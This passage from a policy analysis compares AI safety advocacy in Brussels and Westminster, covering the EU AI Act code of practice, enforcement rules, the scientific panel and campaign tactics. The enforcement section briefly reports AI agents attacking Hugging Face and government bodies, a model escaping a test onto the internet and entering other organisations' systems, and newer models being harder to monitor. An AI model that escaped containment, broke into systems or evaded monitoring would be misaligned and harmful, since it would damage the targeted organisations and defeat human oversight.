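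Ireland's work on AI itself consisted mostly of meetings. Its summit in Dublin on 14 October was about using AI to make Europe more competitive. EU leaders met there on 13 November for what Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes as their first in-depth discussion of AI. They mainly discussed investment and reducing dependence on foreign technology, but also safety. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said they would return to AI governance in February 2027. On 19 November the Council approved conclusions on teaching people AI skills, but these create no duties for developers.

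Ireland also chaired the AI Board, where national officials coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that on 18 November the board discussed recent incidents and the automation of AI research, both central concerns of frontier AI groups.

Lithuania takes over the Council presidency on 1 January 2027, followed by Greece in July. The Lithuanian government approved its programme in early November. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania prioritises defence and economic security for EU presidency* (2026) lists its priorities as defence, support for Ukraine and reducing economic dependence on countries outside the EU. BNS's *Lietuvos pirmininkavimo ES Tarybai programoje* (2026) adds simpler regulation, technological self-reliance and cybersecurity. Neither report mentions frontier AI rules, so Lithuanian officials would probably be more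 receptive to advocates who talked about AI agents breaking into computer systems than to advocates who asked for another AI law.

Lithuania will have less control over some of the AI discussions that matter most to it. Costa sets the agenda for the leaders' debate in February. Under new rules, the AI Board will also elect its chair for two-year terms, starting at its next meeting, which is expected in March.

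## Codes, implementing acts and AI Office consultations

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties take up less than a page of the law. Parliament and the Council left open exactly which risks a developer has to test for, how thorough the tests must be and when somebody outside the company has to check them.

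Leaving the details to a code was partly sensible, because a detailed list of tests written in 2021 would have been out of date before it applied. It also helped end the 2023 dispute over foundation models. Since the final vote, officials and independent experts have therefore made many of the decisions that matter most for frontier AI.

### Writing the code of practice

The AI Office published an open call for participants in July 2024. More than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest, and the Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl.

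The AI Office also appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, who had argued for binding rules in 2023, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Participants could comment on the text but had no vote, so a group that wanted a change had to convince the chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote it.

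Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates of the three drafts. The table also tracks one disputed item, large-scale illegal discrimination, through each draft.

| Version | Published | Time for written comments | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks | On the list of systemic risks |
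| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Nearly four weeks, over Christmas | On the list |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Optional |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | Off the list, but developers must consider fundamental rights when looking for other risks |

The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which the chairs missed by more than two months.

### How discrimination left the list

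The list matters because developers who follow the code have to assess every risk on it. For other risks, they have more freedom to decide whether there is anything to assess.

Google and Microsoft both asked national governments to support moving discrimination to the optional category. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained their lobbying papers and found that the two companies had worded the request identically. The third draft made the change they had asked for.

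A reasonable argument for the change was that the AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, whereas discrimination often comes from how an employer or bank uses an ordinary system, which the high-risk rules cover. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, pointed out that the law's introductory text gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. A biased model can also spread its bias to every product that other companies build on it.

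In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), other organisations complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, that the third draft also made checks for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. Less than a year later, the Grok scandal led the EU to ban systems without reasonable safeguards against such images. Eight current and former MEPs also wrote to Virkkunen. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

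The identical wording is strong evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the chairs may have accepted the legal argument on its merits. The final code made a small concession to the critics by requiring developers to look for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Groups worried about frontier AI did better. The final list has four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Not every company accepted this list, and Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected to two of the categories in the third draft. The frontier groups also had a setback on the automation of AI research. The first draft listed it as a risk in itself, but the final code includes it among several abilities that developers must consider as possible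 sources of risk.

The chairs had to settle a similar argument over outside testing. The third draft called for external assessment before release, but the human rights group WITNESS (2025) complained that companies could avoid it, for example if they had enough in-house expertise. The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that outside assessors would only examine risks the developer had already identified. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, industry groups called these assessments burdensome and argued that there were too few qualified assessors. Under the final code, a developer must bring in outside evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

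### Workshops for developers

Developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. They attended dedicated workshops, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited. Other participants said they never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They couldn't unmute themselves or type comments, and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

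The report comes from a group that campaigns against corporate influence, and several of its sources are anonymous. But the European Commission (2025) itself announced dedicated workshops for developers and national governments when it published the third draft, and said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society to some workshops. At a workshop with civil society groups after that draft, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible, according to a participant from Article 19.

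Some special access for developers was justified, because they know which tests they can carry out and the code would achieve little if nobody could follow it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, which was true of the full list but not of the workshops.

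The gap apparently widened towards the end. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had received exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, so they were well informed but not neutral.

Companies had another advantage because signing the code was voluntary. If all the large developers had refused, the code would have looked like a failure, so a threat not to sign was worth taking seriously. Meta said in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. In April, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to Euronews (2025).

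Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating the strength of its position. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the AI Act and must show by some other method that it does, which may take more work than following the code.

Most of the large developers signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the first 26, and Anthropic signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still hadn't signed in January 2026, according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

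### Secondary rules and who can stop them

The Commission can also settle details through binding acts. For an implementing act, officials write a draft, usually publish it for four weeks of comment, and send it to a committee of experts from the 27 governments. The committee votes by qualified majority, and Parliament has no veto. If the committee votes against the draft, the Commission can't adopt it but can revise it or appeal to a more senior committee.

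For a delegated act, the Commission consults national experts but doesn't need their approval. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect unless 361 MEPs or a qualified majority of governments vote to object.

These measures matter most for frontier models:

| Measure | Type | What had happened |
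|---|---|---|
| Making a code of practice valid across the EU | Implementing act | The Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate in August 2025, which does not have this effect |
| Setting up the scientific panel | Implementing act | Adopted on 7 March 2025 |
| Procedures for evaluations and fines | Implementing act | Adopted on 20 July 2026 |
| Changing the computing threshold for systemic risk | Delegated act | The Commission's July 2025 guidelines kept the original figure |

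A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. If the Commission raised this threshold to 10^26, models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would escape the presumption, and the strictest duties would apply to them only if the Commission classified them individually. Companies could argue for the increase on the grounds that 10^25 is no longer exceptional. Advocates could reply that the threshold should fall because newer training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

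The public comment period also comes later in the process than it seems. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that national officials would discuss the planned rules on evaluations and fines on 15 December 2025. The Commission published its draft almost three months later, on 12 March 2026. As with the omnibus, groups with a contact in a national ministry had a head start.

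### What changed after one consultation

The act on evaluations and fines governs how the Commission gets access to a model, whom it hires to test the model and how a developer can defend itself. Uuk (2026) wrote one submission to the consultation, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, for the Future of Life Institute. Another came from CCIA Europe (2026), which represents large technology companies. The table compares their requests with the draft, as PPC Land (2026) describes it, and with the final act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

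| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Request | Final act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer the Commission's preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Outside experts' interests | No declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | Declaration required |
| Experts who lose their independence | No rule on removal | Uuk: the Commission must remove them | The Commission may remove them |
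| Developers' objections to an expert | No procedure | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Developers may submit their concerns |
| Emergency measures before a case opens | Allowed | CCIA Europe: delete; Uuk: allow them later too | Unchanged |
| Results of evaluations | No duty to publish | Uuk: publish summaries | No duty to publish |
| Evidence from civil society | No procedure | Uuk: a formal procedure | No procedure |

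The declaration of interests is the institute's clearest apparent success. Uuk had pointed out, citing Article 10, that the Commission's earlier act on the scientific panel already required one, and the final act requires a declaration "within the meaning of" that article. Another submission may have made the same point, or officials may have noticed the gap themselves, but public documents rarely show a closer match between a submission and the final text.

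AI & Partners, a small Dutch business association, may have influenced the wording on access. The draft let the Commission demand every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. On the day it was published, the association replied that access should be "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final act still allows employee-level access but says access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The change can't be credited to AI & Partners alone, because proportionality is a standard principle of EU law and CCIA Europe had also raised it.

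Much of the institute's submission defended provisions already in the draft. It supported emergency measures, employee-level access and the power to make a developer switch off logs that would show what evaluators were doing. CCIA Europe wanted to remove or narrow all three, arguing for instance that switching off logs would weaken security. The Commission kept all three, with some changes in wording. It might have done so without the submission, but officials who want to resist industry can do so more easily if somebody has explained in writing why a power is needed.

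The institute's failure to get results published matters more than its small gains. If the Commission finds a model dangerous and settles the matter privately with the developer, campaigners may never learn what it found.

### A panel that can raise the alarm

Advocates can also influence the AI Office through its panel of scientific advisers. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in academia. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society.

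The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but the Commission hasn't classified it that way. A simple majority of members must approve the alert, which has to identify the developer and give facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model, but doesn't have to.

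Panel members can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office can refuse. A third of the members, or 20 out of 60, must agree to ask, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The panel's influence so far seems to have come from ordinary advice. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about loss of control and then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. It mentions no formal alert. A researcher who worked out what a company should explain about its testing could therefore see the question reach that company within weeks, without persuading any politician. But the Commission chooses the panel, so advocates can't count on its members sharing their concerns.

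The AI Act also has an Advisory Forum of 174 members from academia, civil society and industry. On 16 November it elected two co-chairs, one of them from CDT's European office. The forum covers the whole law, so it divides its time between frontier models and other subjects, such as technical standards and AI companions.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Before then it had to rely on companies' goodwill, as AISI still does. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

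The summer's incidents immediately tested the new powers. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had escaped from a test onto the internet and entered the systems of three organisations. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In August the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen didn't name the developers. She later said the requests covered whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

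OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In November, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that newer models were harder to monitor.

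A developer that refuses such a request, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation can be fined, even if it has broken no other rule. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to set out preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond.

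### Does the law cover an escape during testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents, because the agents were being tested when they escaped.

The Commission can argue that the law covers some of what happens before release, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can also argue that the exemption doesn't apply because it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached a real company, Hugging Face. But OpenAI hadn't meant to test its agents there, so a court might not accept that argument.

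Much may depend on which models escaped. The exemption for work before release would be a stronger defence if the company was testing a model that had never been on sale than if it was testing one it already sold in Europe. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen considers existing law perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. If the EU's courts disagree, the AI Act will have much the same weakness as British ministers' plan to regulate AI at the point of use, and the Commission will have to propose an amendment to fix it.

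The AI omnibus widened the AI Office's powers, so the Office now directly supervises many AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model. It can therefore examine OpenAI's ChatGPT as well as the model behind it, while national authorities still supervise areas such as law enforcement and banking. One regulator can trace a problem from the model to the product, but the AI Office has more work to do.

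The AI Office may have too few staff for this work. In 2026 Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. AISI employs more than twice as many technical specialists. Enforcement could also strain relations with the US, since Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

### What it costs to take part

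This work is slow and hard for supporters to see. The code took almost a year from the call for participants to the final text, and many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow all of it. A person who leaves halfway through takes much of the organisation's knowledge with them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that deadlines to apply for a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had received the document they were to discuss.

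Groups also need technical expertise, because general statements about the dangers of AI don't give officials anything to put in the text. To argue that evaluators should see a model without its safeguards, Uuk had to explain that safeguards can hide what the model can do. The final act does not mention models without safeguards, but it prohibits technical restrictions that would seriously hinder an evaluation.

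Campaigners who think a process is unfair also have to decide whether to stay in it. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the talks on the code. Other groups feared that taking part made a weak text look legitimate, but stayed because they expected the text to be weaker without them. Staying was probably the better choice for frontier AI groups, because the risks that most concerned them remained on the code's list. The choice was harder for groups working on discrimination, which successive drafts gave less weight.

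A few frontier groups have tried to make enforcement a public issue. In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French centre CeSIA sent an open letter to EU leaders, with two MEPs and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among the signatories. According to Uuk's summary, the groups want the EU to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties still depend on companies describing themselves accurately.

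## What happens when a tactic is moved from one system to the other

The Future Society and its partners wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, using a method more familiar in London, where campaigners often address the prime minister directly. Other groups have taken whole campaigns abroad. PauseAI, the international movement that includes PauseAI UK, brought its volunteers to the European Parliament, and ControlAI took its briefings to Canada and Germany.

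None of these campaigns had produced a law by December 2026. There is even less evidence about moving tactics from Brussels to Westminster, because no Brussels-based AI safety group appears to have run a sustained campaign there. Any view of how Brussels tactics would work at Westminster is an inference from the rules.

| Tactic | Westminster: who can deliver | Westminster: where it breaks | Brussels: who can deliver | Brussels: where it breaks |
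|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge by legislators | Ministers, if they fear losing a vote | There is no bill to vote on | Rapporteurs and shadows, on an open proposal | The signatories have no role on a proposal |
| Complete draft bill | Ministers, though any MP can introduce it | It gets no debating time | The Commission | Nobody else can introduce it |
| Precisely worded amendment | The minister in charge of the bill | The government's majority rejects it | A rapporteur or a national government | Negotiators trade it away, or no proposal is open |
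| Technical consultation response | Ministers and their officials | There is no frontier AI law to fill in | Commission officials | Officials resist requests that would cost them control |
| Public pressure on one leader | The prime minister | The leader offers something short of a law | The Commission president, for a proposal only | Parliament or the governments refuse |

### Twelve signatures in Brussels

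ControlAI's 125 British signatories had no government AI bill to vote on, and the MPs among them couldn't make ministers introduce one. In April 2023, a much smaller group of MEPs signed *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Tudorache, Benifei and colleagues, 2023), which committed them to "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models". They were able to deliver this, and Parliament adopted such rules two months later.

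All 12 signatories had a formal role on the AI Act. Two were its rapporteurs, eight were shadow rapporteurs and two had drafted other committees' opinions. They belonged to five political groups that together held most of the seats. The letter is poor evidence that pledges change minds, since these members were already writing the rules they promised. But it shows that a campaign in Brussels needs few signatures if they come from the members working on the law.

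Brando Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, who both signed in 2023, later signed letters about decisions that weren't theirs to make. In March 2025 they signed Benifei, Artigas and colleagues' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), as did Carme Artigas, who had led the AI Act negotiations for the national governments. By then the code of practice was controlled by its chairs and the Commission, and the critics won only a small concession. That September, Euronews reported, the two MEPs joined ten Nobel laureates and others in calling for global "red lines" that AI must not cross, which only governments could agree to.

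On 12 November 2026 MEPs partly backed the same idea in a resolution on how AI affects EU institutions. They called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that affect global security. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) gives the vote as 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions. That is more than the 361 votes Parliament needs to formally request a law. But Parliament can't open treaty negotiations, which the Council authorises on the Commission's recommendation.

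Nobody appears to have asked MEPs to sign a pledge like ControlAI's. At the group's British rate of about 94 signatures a year, it would take almost four years to collect 361, a majority of MEPs, and the Commission could still refuse the request. Until Parliament abolished them in 2017, written declarations worked much like early day motions. In 2010 more than half of all MEPs signed one criticising the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on copyright and trademarks, but the Commission finished negotiating the treaty anyway.

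A group could instead wait until a proposal arrives and then brief the dozen people in charge of it, but it can't know who they will be until the committees and political groups choose them.

### The British pledge in Canada and Germany

ControlAI has tried its pledge in two other countries and wrote that its early results there "show that our playbook can be replicated across borders" (ControlAI, 2026). It had one staff member in each country, and over two months in early 2026 the number of lawmakers these two had briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100.

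The results of moving a tactic vary a good deal. In Canada, whose parliament follows the Westminster model, ControlAI names MPs and senators who support its statement, and its staff testified to two Senate committees and two House committees. Martin Champoux signed the statement on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025. ControlAI never got a whole party to sign in Britain.

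In April 2026, ControlAI's German page listed one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias Mieves. Parts of the page still came from ControlAI's campaigns in other countries. It invited members of the House of Lords to sign, offered a bill that ControlAI had presented to "No. 10", and said that Canada should negotiate a treaty.

The pledge may suit Westminster-style parliaments, but with one adviser in each country, differences between the two people could explain the gap just as well. Samuel Buteau, who leads the Canadian work, had been a senior AI safety scientist at a leading institute in Quebec, and briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026 alone. German politicians were also willing to listen. PauseAI's German branch had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the lower house, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building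 it*.

### PauseAI at the European Parliament

PauseAI's Brussels campaign grew out of a British one. In June 2025 PauseAI UK held a training conference in London for about 60 volunteers. One of them, Didier Coeurnelle, then started and paid for a second conference in Brussels, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

About 80 people from 15 countries attended in February 2026. On the last day they met in the European Parliament, where the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář hosted them and the AI researcher Stuart Russell was the main speaker. Eight of the 720 MEPs came. Afterwards around 100 people protested outside, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Five days later, PauseAI and another group organised a march in London that drew about 300 people.

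Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, agreed with PauseAI at the conference but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes build much of their argument on this. They imagine an MEP who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, believes it, and does nothing, because no voters are writing to her about AI and she would lose allies by supporting a pause. They think she needs an organised group of constituents, which PauseAI could provide. They were also asking for donations, because PauseAI's money was due to run out in October 2026.

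They are probably right that voters matter, but a thousand letters from constituents would still leave the imaginary MEP with little to do if she isn't a rapporteur or shadow rapporteur and no proposal on frontier AI is open. She could ask the Commission a question, or vote for a resolution like November's.

Benifei made the most practical proposal at the conference, which was to extend the code of practice. da Rui and Fournes recall him suggesting limits on development once a model passes certain capability thresholds. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives a milder version, in which he said the code could cover companies' internal use of models. In both accounts, an experienced MEP was pointing a protest movement towards technical work with the AI Office. Some volunteers have since met their own MEPs, but nothing public suggests that the code has changed as a result.

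### A finished bill

A complete draft law is most useful where someone sympathetic can introduce it. In London, ControlAI gave its draft bill to the prime minister's office, but the MP Alex Sobel could introduce it without ministers' consent.

No MEP could have done the same. A single German MP couldn't have either, because a bill introduced by members of the Bundestag needs the backing of a parliamentary group or 5% of the members.

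Parliament's 2020 request for a law on AI liability was the nearest thing in Brussels to a complete draft bill. MEPs attached the full text of a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI liable even if they weren't at fault, and required them to have insurance. The directive the Commission eventually proposed still depended on fault. If the 626 MEPs who backed the request couldn't get the Commission to use their text, an advocacy group is unlikely to manage it alone. Its lawyers would do better to split their own draft bill into separate clauses and wait for a Commission proposal where some of them would fit.

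### One good clause

Amendments work better as a tactic in Brussels than at Westminster, at least while a proposal is open. Two groups went to different MPs with amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel put forward NC12, and Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, tabled a proposal from PauseAI UK. Nobody at Westminster had the job of combining them, and a minister with a majority has no need to. In the European Parliament, a rapporteur would have had a reason to merge the two into a compromise, if only to win votes from more political groups.

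The AI Act gives the Commission some of the power NC12 would have created. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it has no special emergency power over data centres. Recall powers are a standard part of EU product law, so the idea needed no campaign, and its adoption doesn't prove that Brussels is friendlier to such clauses. But an advocate who wanted one there only had to defend a familiar tool, whereas Sobel had to persuade ministers to accept a new one.

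By autumn 2026, proposing a new clause was a more promising tactic in London than in Brussels. The AI omnibus was finished, so MEPs had no proposal on frontier models to amend. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still in the Lords, where a proposed clause could at least have forced a debate.

### Answering a consultation

Brussels groups seem to have their clearest advantage in consultation responses. The Future of Life Institute probably helped get a declaration of interests into the Commission's rules on model evaluations. Britain had no equivalent rules for it to comment on.

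Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) helps explain when such responses work. Klüver used software to compare the positions in 2,696 submissions on 56 Commission proposals with the Commission's text before and after consultation. Organisations did better when their whole side of an argument could offer more information, citizen support and economic weight. A small group's own size mattered less than who agreed with it. This suggests that the institute's submission would have had more influence on points that scientists or smaller companies also made. However, the method measures whether a text moved towards a group's position and can't prove that the group caused the change.

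The best recent British example is the consultation ministers held in the winter of 2024–25 on letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. They received more than 11,500 responses, and only about 3% of those who answered online supported that option. Ministers retreated from the plan but didn't replace it with a new law. A large public response can therefore stop a government plan in London, especially when people's incomes are at stake, but frontier AI groups needed ministers to take new action.

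A mass response to a consultation might have less effect in Brussels, because Commission officials look for near-identical answers and analyse them separately as a campaign. ControlAI and PauseAI both rely on tools that let supporters send a message in about a minute. These tools are better suited to emailing an MP than to answering a consultation on evaluation procedures.

### Burnham and von der Leyen

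The British prime minister can deliver more than anyone else in this comparison and could probably turn a testing bill into law within a year or two, while the Commission president can only start the legislative process.

Campaigners in Brussels therefore tend to write to more than one institution at once. The campaigning network WeMove Europe addressed its August 2026 petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, to the Commission, Parliament and all the member states. It wanted companies to prove that their most powerful systems were safe before building or releasing them, and wanted the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* on the AI omnibus went to MEPs, the Cypriot presidency and the governments' representatives.

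Ursula von der Leyen spoke about a slowdown on 16 September in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, reports that she offered to arrange a discussion with the big labs on how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier". She gave no date and named no companies. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Britain, Canada and others, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

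Her stated reason, which had little to do with petitions, was that the heads of the most advanced companies had said it was time to slow down. If the developers thought so, she told MEPs, "then we should be too". The phrase she borrowed came from an essay Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published four days earlier. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him the same day, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed.

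Burnham made his promise on AI standards at the United Nations six days after von der Leyen's speech, and at Labour's conference he spoke of a "new global code", as Breese reports. Both leaders chose talks, although each could have gone further alone. Burnham could have announced a bill, and von der Leyen's Commission already had legal powers over these companies. In both systems, pressure on a leader seems to stop working when the leader finds a response that is easier than making a law.

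Advocates in London face an extra risk because the governing party can replace the prime minister between elections, as Labour did in July. Von der Leyen's term as Commission president runs until 2029.

### The way in through national capitals

Westminster methods can work in Brussels through national parliaments. Every government in the Council answers to one, so a campaign that can't get an MEP to propose anything might still persuade national MPs to change how their government votes.

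Germany is an obvious place to try because it has about 19% of the EU's population. Before the government takes part in making an EU law, it has to let the Bundestag give an opinion. It must take that opinion into account but can depart from it. After the 2025 election, the governing parties had 328 of the 630 seats, so 14 rebels could outvote the rest of the coalition if every opposition member joined them. The same calculation for the Commons gives 84. But the other parties refuse to rely on the votes of the far-right AfD, which has about half of the opposition's seats, so the number needed in practice is much higher.

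Denmark's parliament has more control over how its ministers vote in Brussels. Ministers take their negotiating position to its European Affairs Committee, and can't go ahead if parties with a majority of seats object. A pledge by Danish MPs could therefore bind a minister, but Denmark's vote carries less weight because the country has only a little over 1% of the EU's population.

No AI safety group is known to have changed a government's Council position in this way. In its entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), PauseAI Germany asks for an international ban on superintelligence and an agency like the one for nuclear energy to approve training runs. This is a demand for a treaty, and it includes nothing German officials could say about the next compromise text.

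The campaign against ACTA shows that national protests can influence an EU decision. In early 2012 large protests against the treaty began in Poland, whose government had just signed it. Within about two weeks Donald Tusk, then prime minister, suspended ratification, and other governments hesitated too. That July MEPs rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. In a 2014 study, Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo concluded that citizen groups had beaten well-funded business groups by winning over the public. This is a hopeful example for PauseAI, but its situation is different because the ACTA protesters wanted to block a treaty, and many of them believed it threatened their everyday use of the internet.

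### What comparative studies find

Few researchers have compared lobbying in London and Brussels directly. The closest large study, Christine Mahoney's *Brussels versus Washington* (2008), drew on interviews with 149 lobbyists working on 47 policy issues. Lobbying in Washington more often ended with one side, usually business, winning outright, while in Brussels more of the participants got some of what they wanted. Mahoney linked this to American politicians' dependence on private donors in elections. Lobbyists in Brussels also used public campaigns less, partly because Europe has few media outlets that reach voters in every country.

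The second finding fits PauseAI's modest turnout in Brussels. The first fits the AI Act and the omnibus, where nearly every side won something, but it may not apply well to London, because Britain limits what parties can spend on elections and its ministers have a majority, so they win outright. Mahoney also found that the issue itself mattered a lot. Lobbyists in both cities studied were less likely to succeed on large, contested questions.

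*Insiders versus Outsiders* (Dür and Mateo, 2016) draws on a survey of associations in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain. Business associations relied more on direct contact with governments, while citizen groups turned more to parliaments and the public. This pattern broadly held across five quite different countries. If it also holds in Britain, ControlAI may concentrate on backbenchers less because of how Westminster works than because it is a small campaign group that ministers have little reason to meet.

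### Do institutions explain much?

That last point leads to the serious objection that London and Brussels often changed direction together, under the same outside pressures. On this view, advocates should study public attention, industry and Washington, and worry less about rapporteurs and private members' bills.

| Shared pressure | What London did | What Brussels did |
|---|---|---|
| New US administration, early 2025 | Postponed the AI bill | Announced the withdrawal of the liability directive, but general-purpose duties still began that August |
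| Industry demands, 2025 to mid-2026 | Left an AI bill out of the King's Speech | Passed a law to delay the high-risk rules |
| Attacks by AI agents, from July 2026 | Negotiated access to models and considered compulsory near-miss reports | Demanded information under the AI Act |

The objection is right about timing. Neither system's rules changed much between 2024 and 2026, so the rules can't explain why both systems retreated and then became active again. American pressure and the run of incidents are both plausible common causes. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in February 2026 that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and by October Breese could also cite reports of agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada.

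It is weaker on what each place did next. British ministers could postpone their bill without a vote, but the Commission needed a new law to delay rules that had already passed, and this gave civil society groups a chance to win back the registration duty. After July the Commission could demand answers, while British ministers could only request them. Not all of this activity was a response to the incidents. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people, but its enforcement powers were about to begin on a date the EU had set in 2024.

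Where AI developers are based matters in both systems. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), some MEPs doubted that von der Leyen could do much about companies outside Europe, and British ministers express the same doubt about their own influence over foreign companies. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, told MEPs that the EU had leverage anyway, because the most advanced chips depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML using German optics. That is true, but the Dutch government would largely decide whether to restrict exports, and it would expect a strong American reaction.

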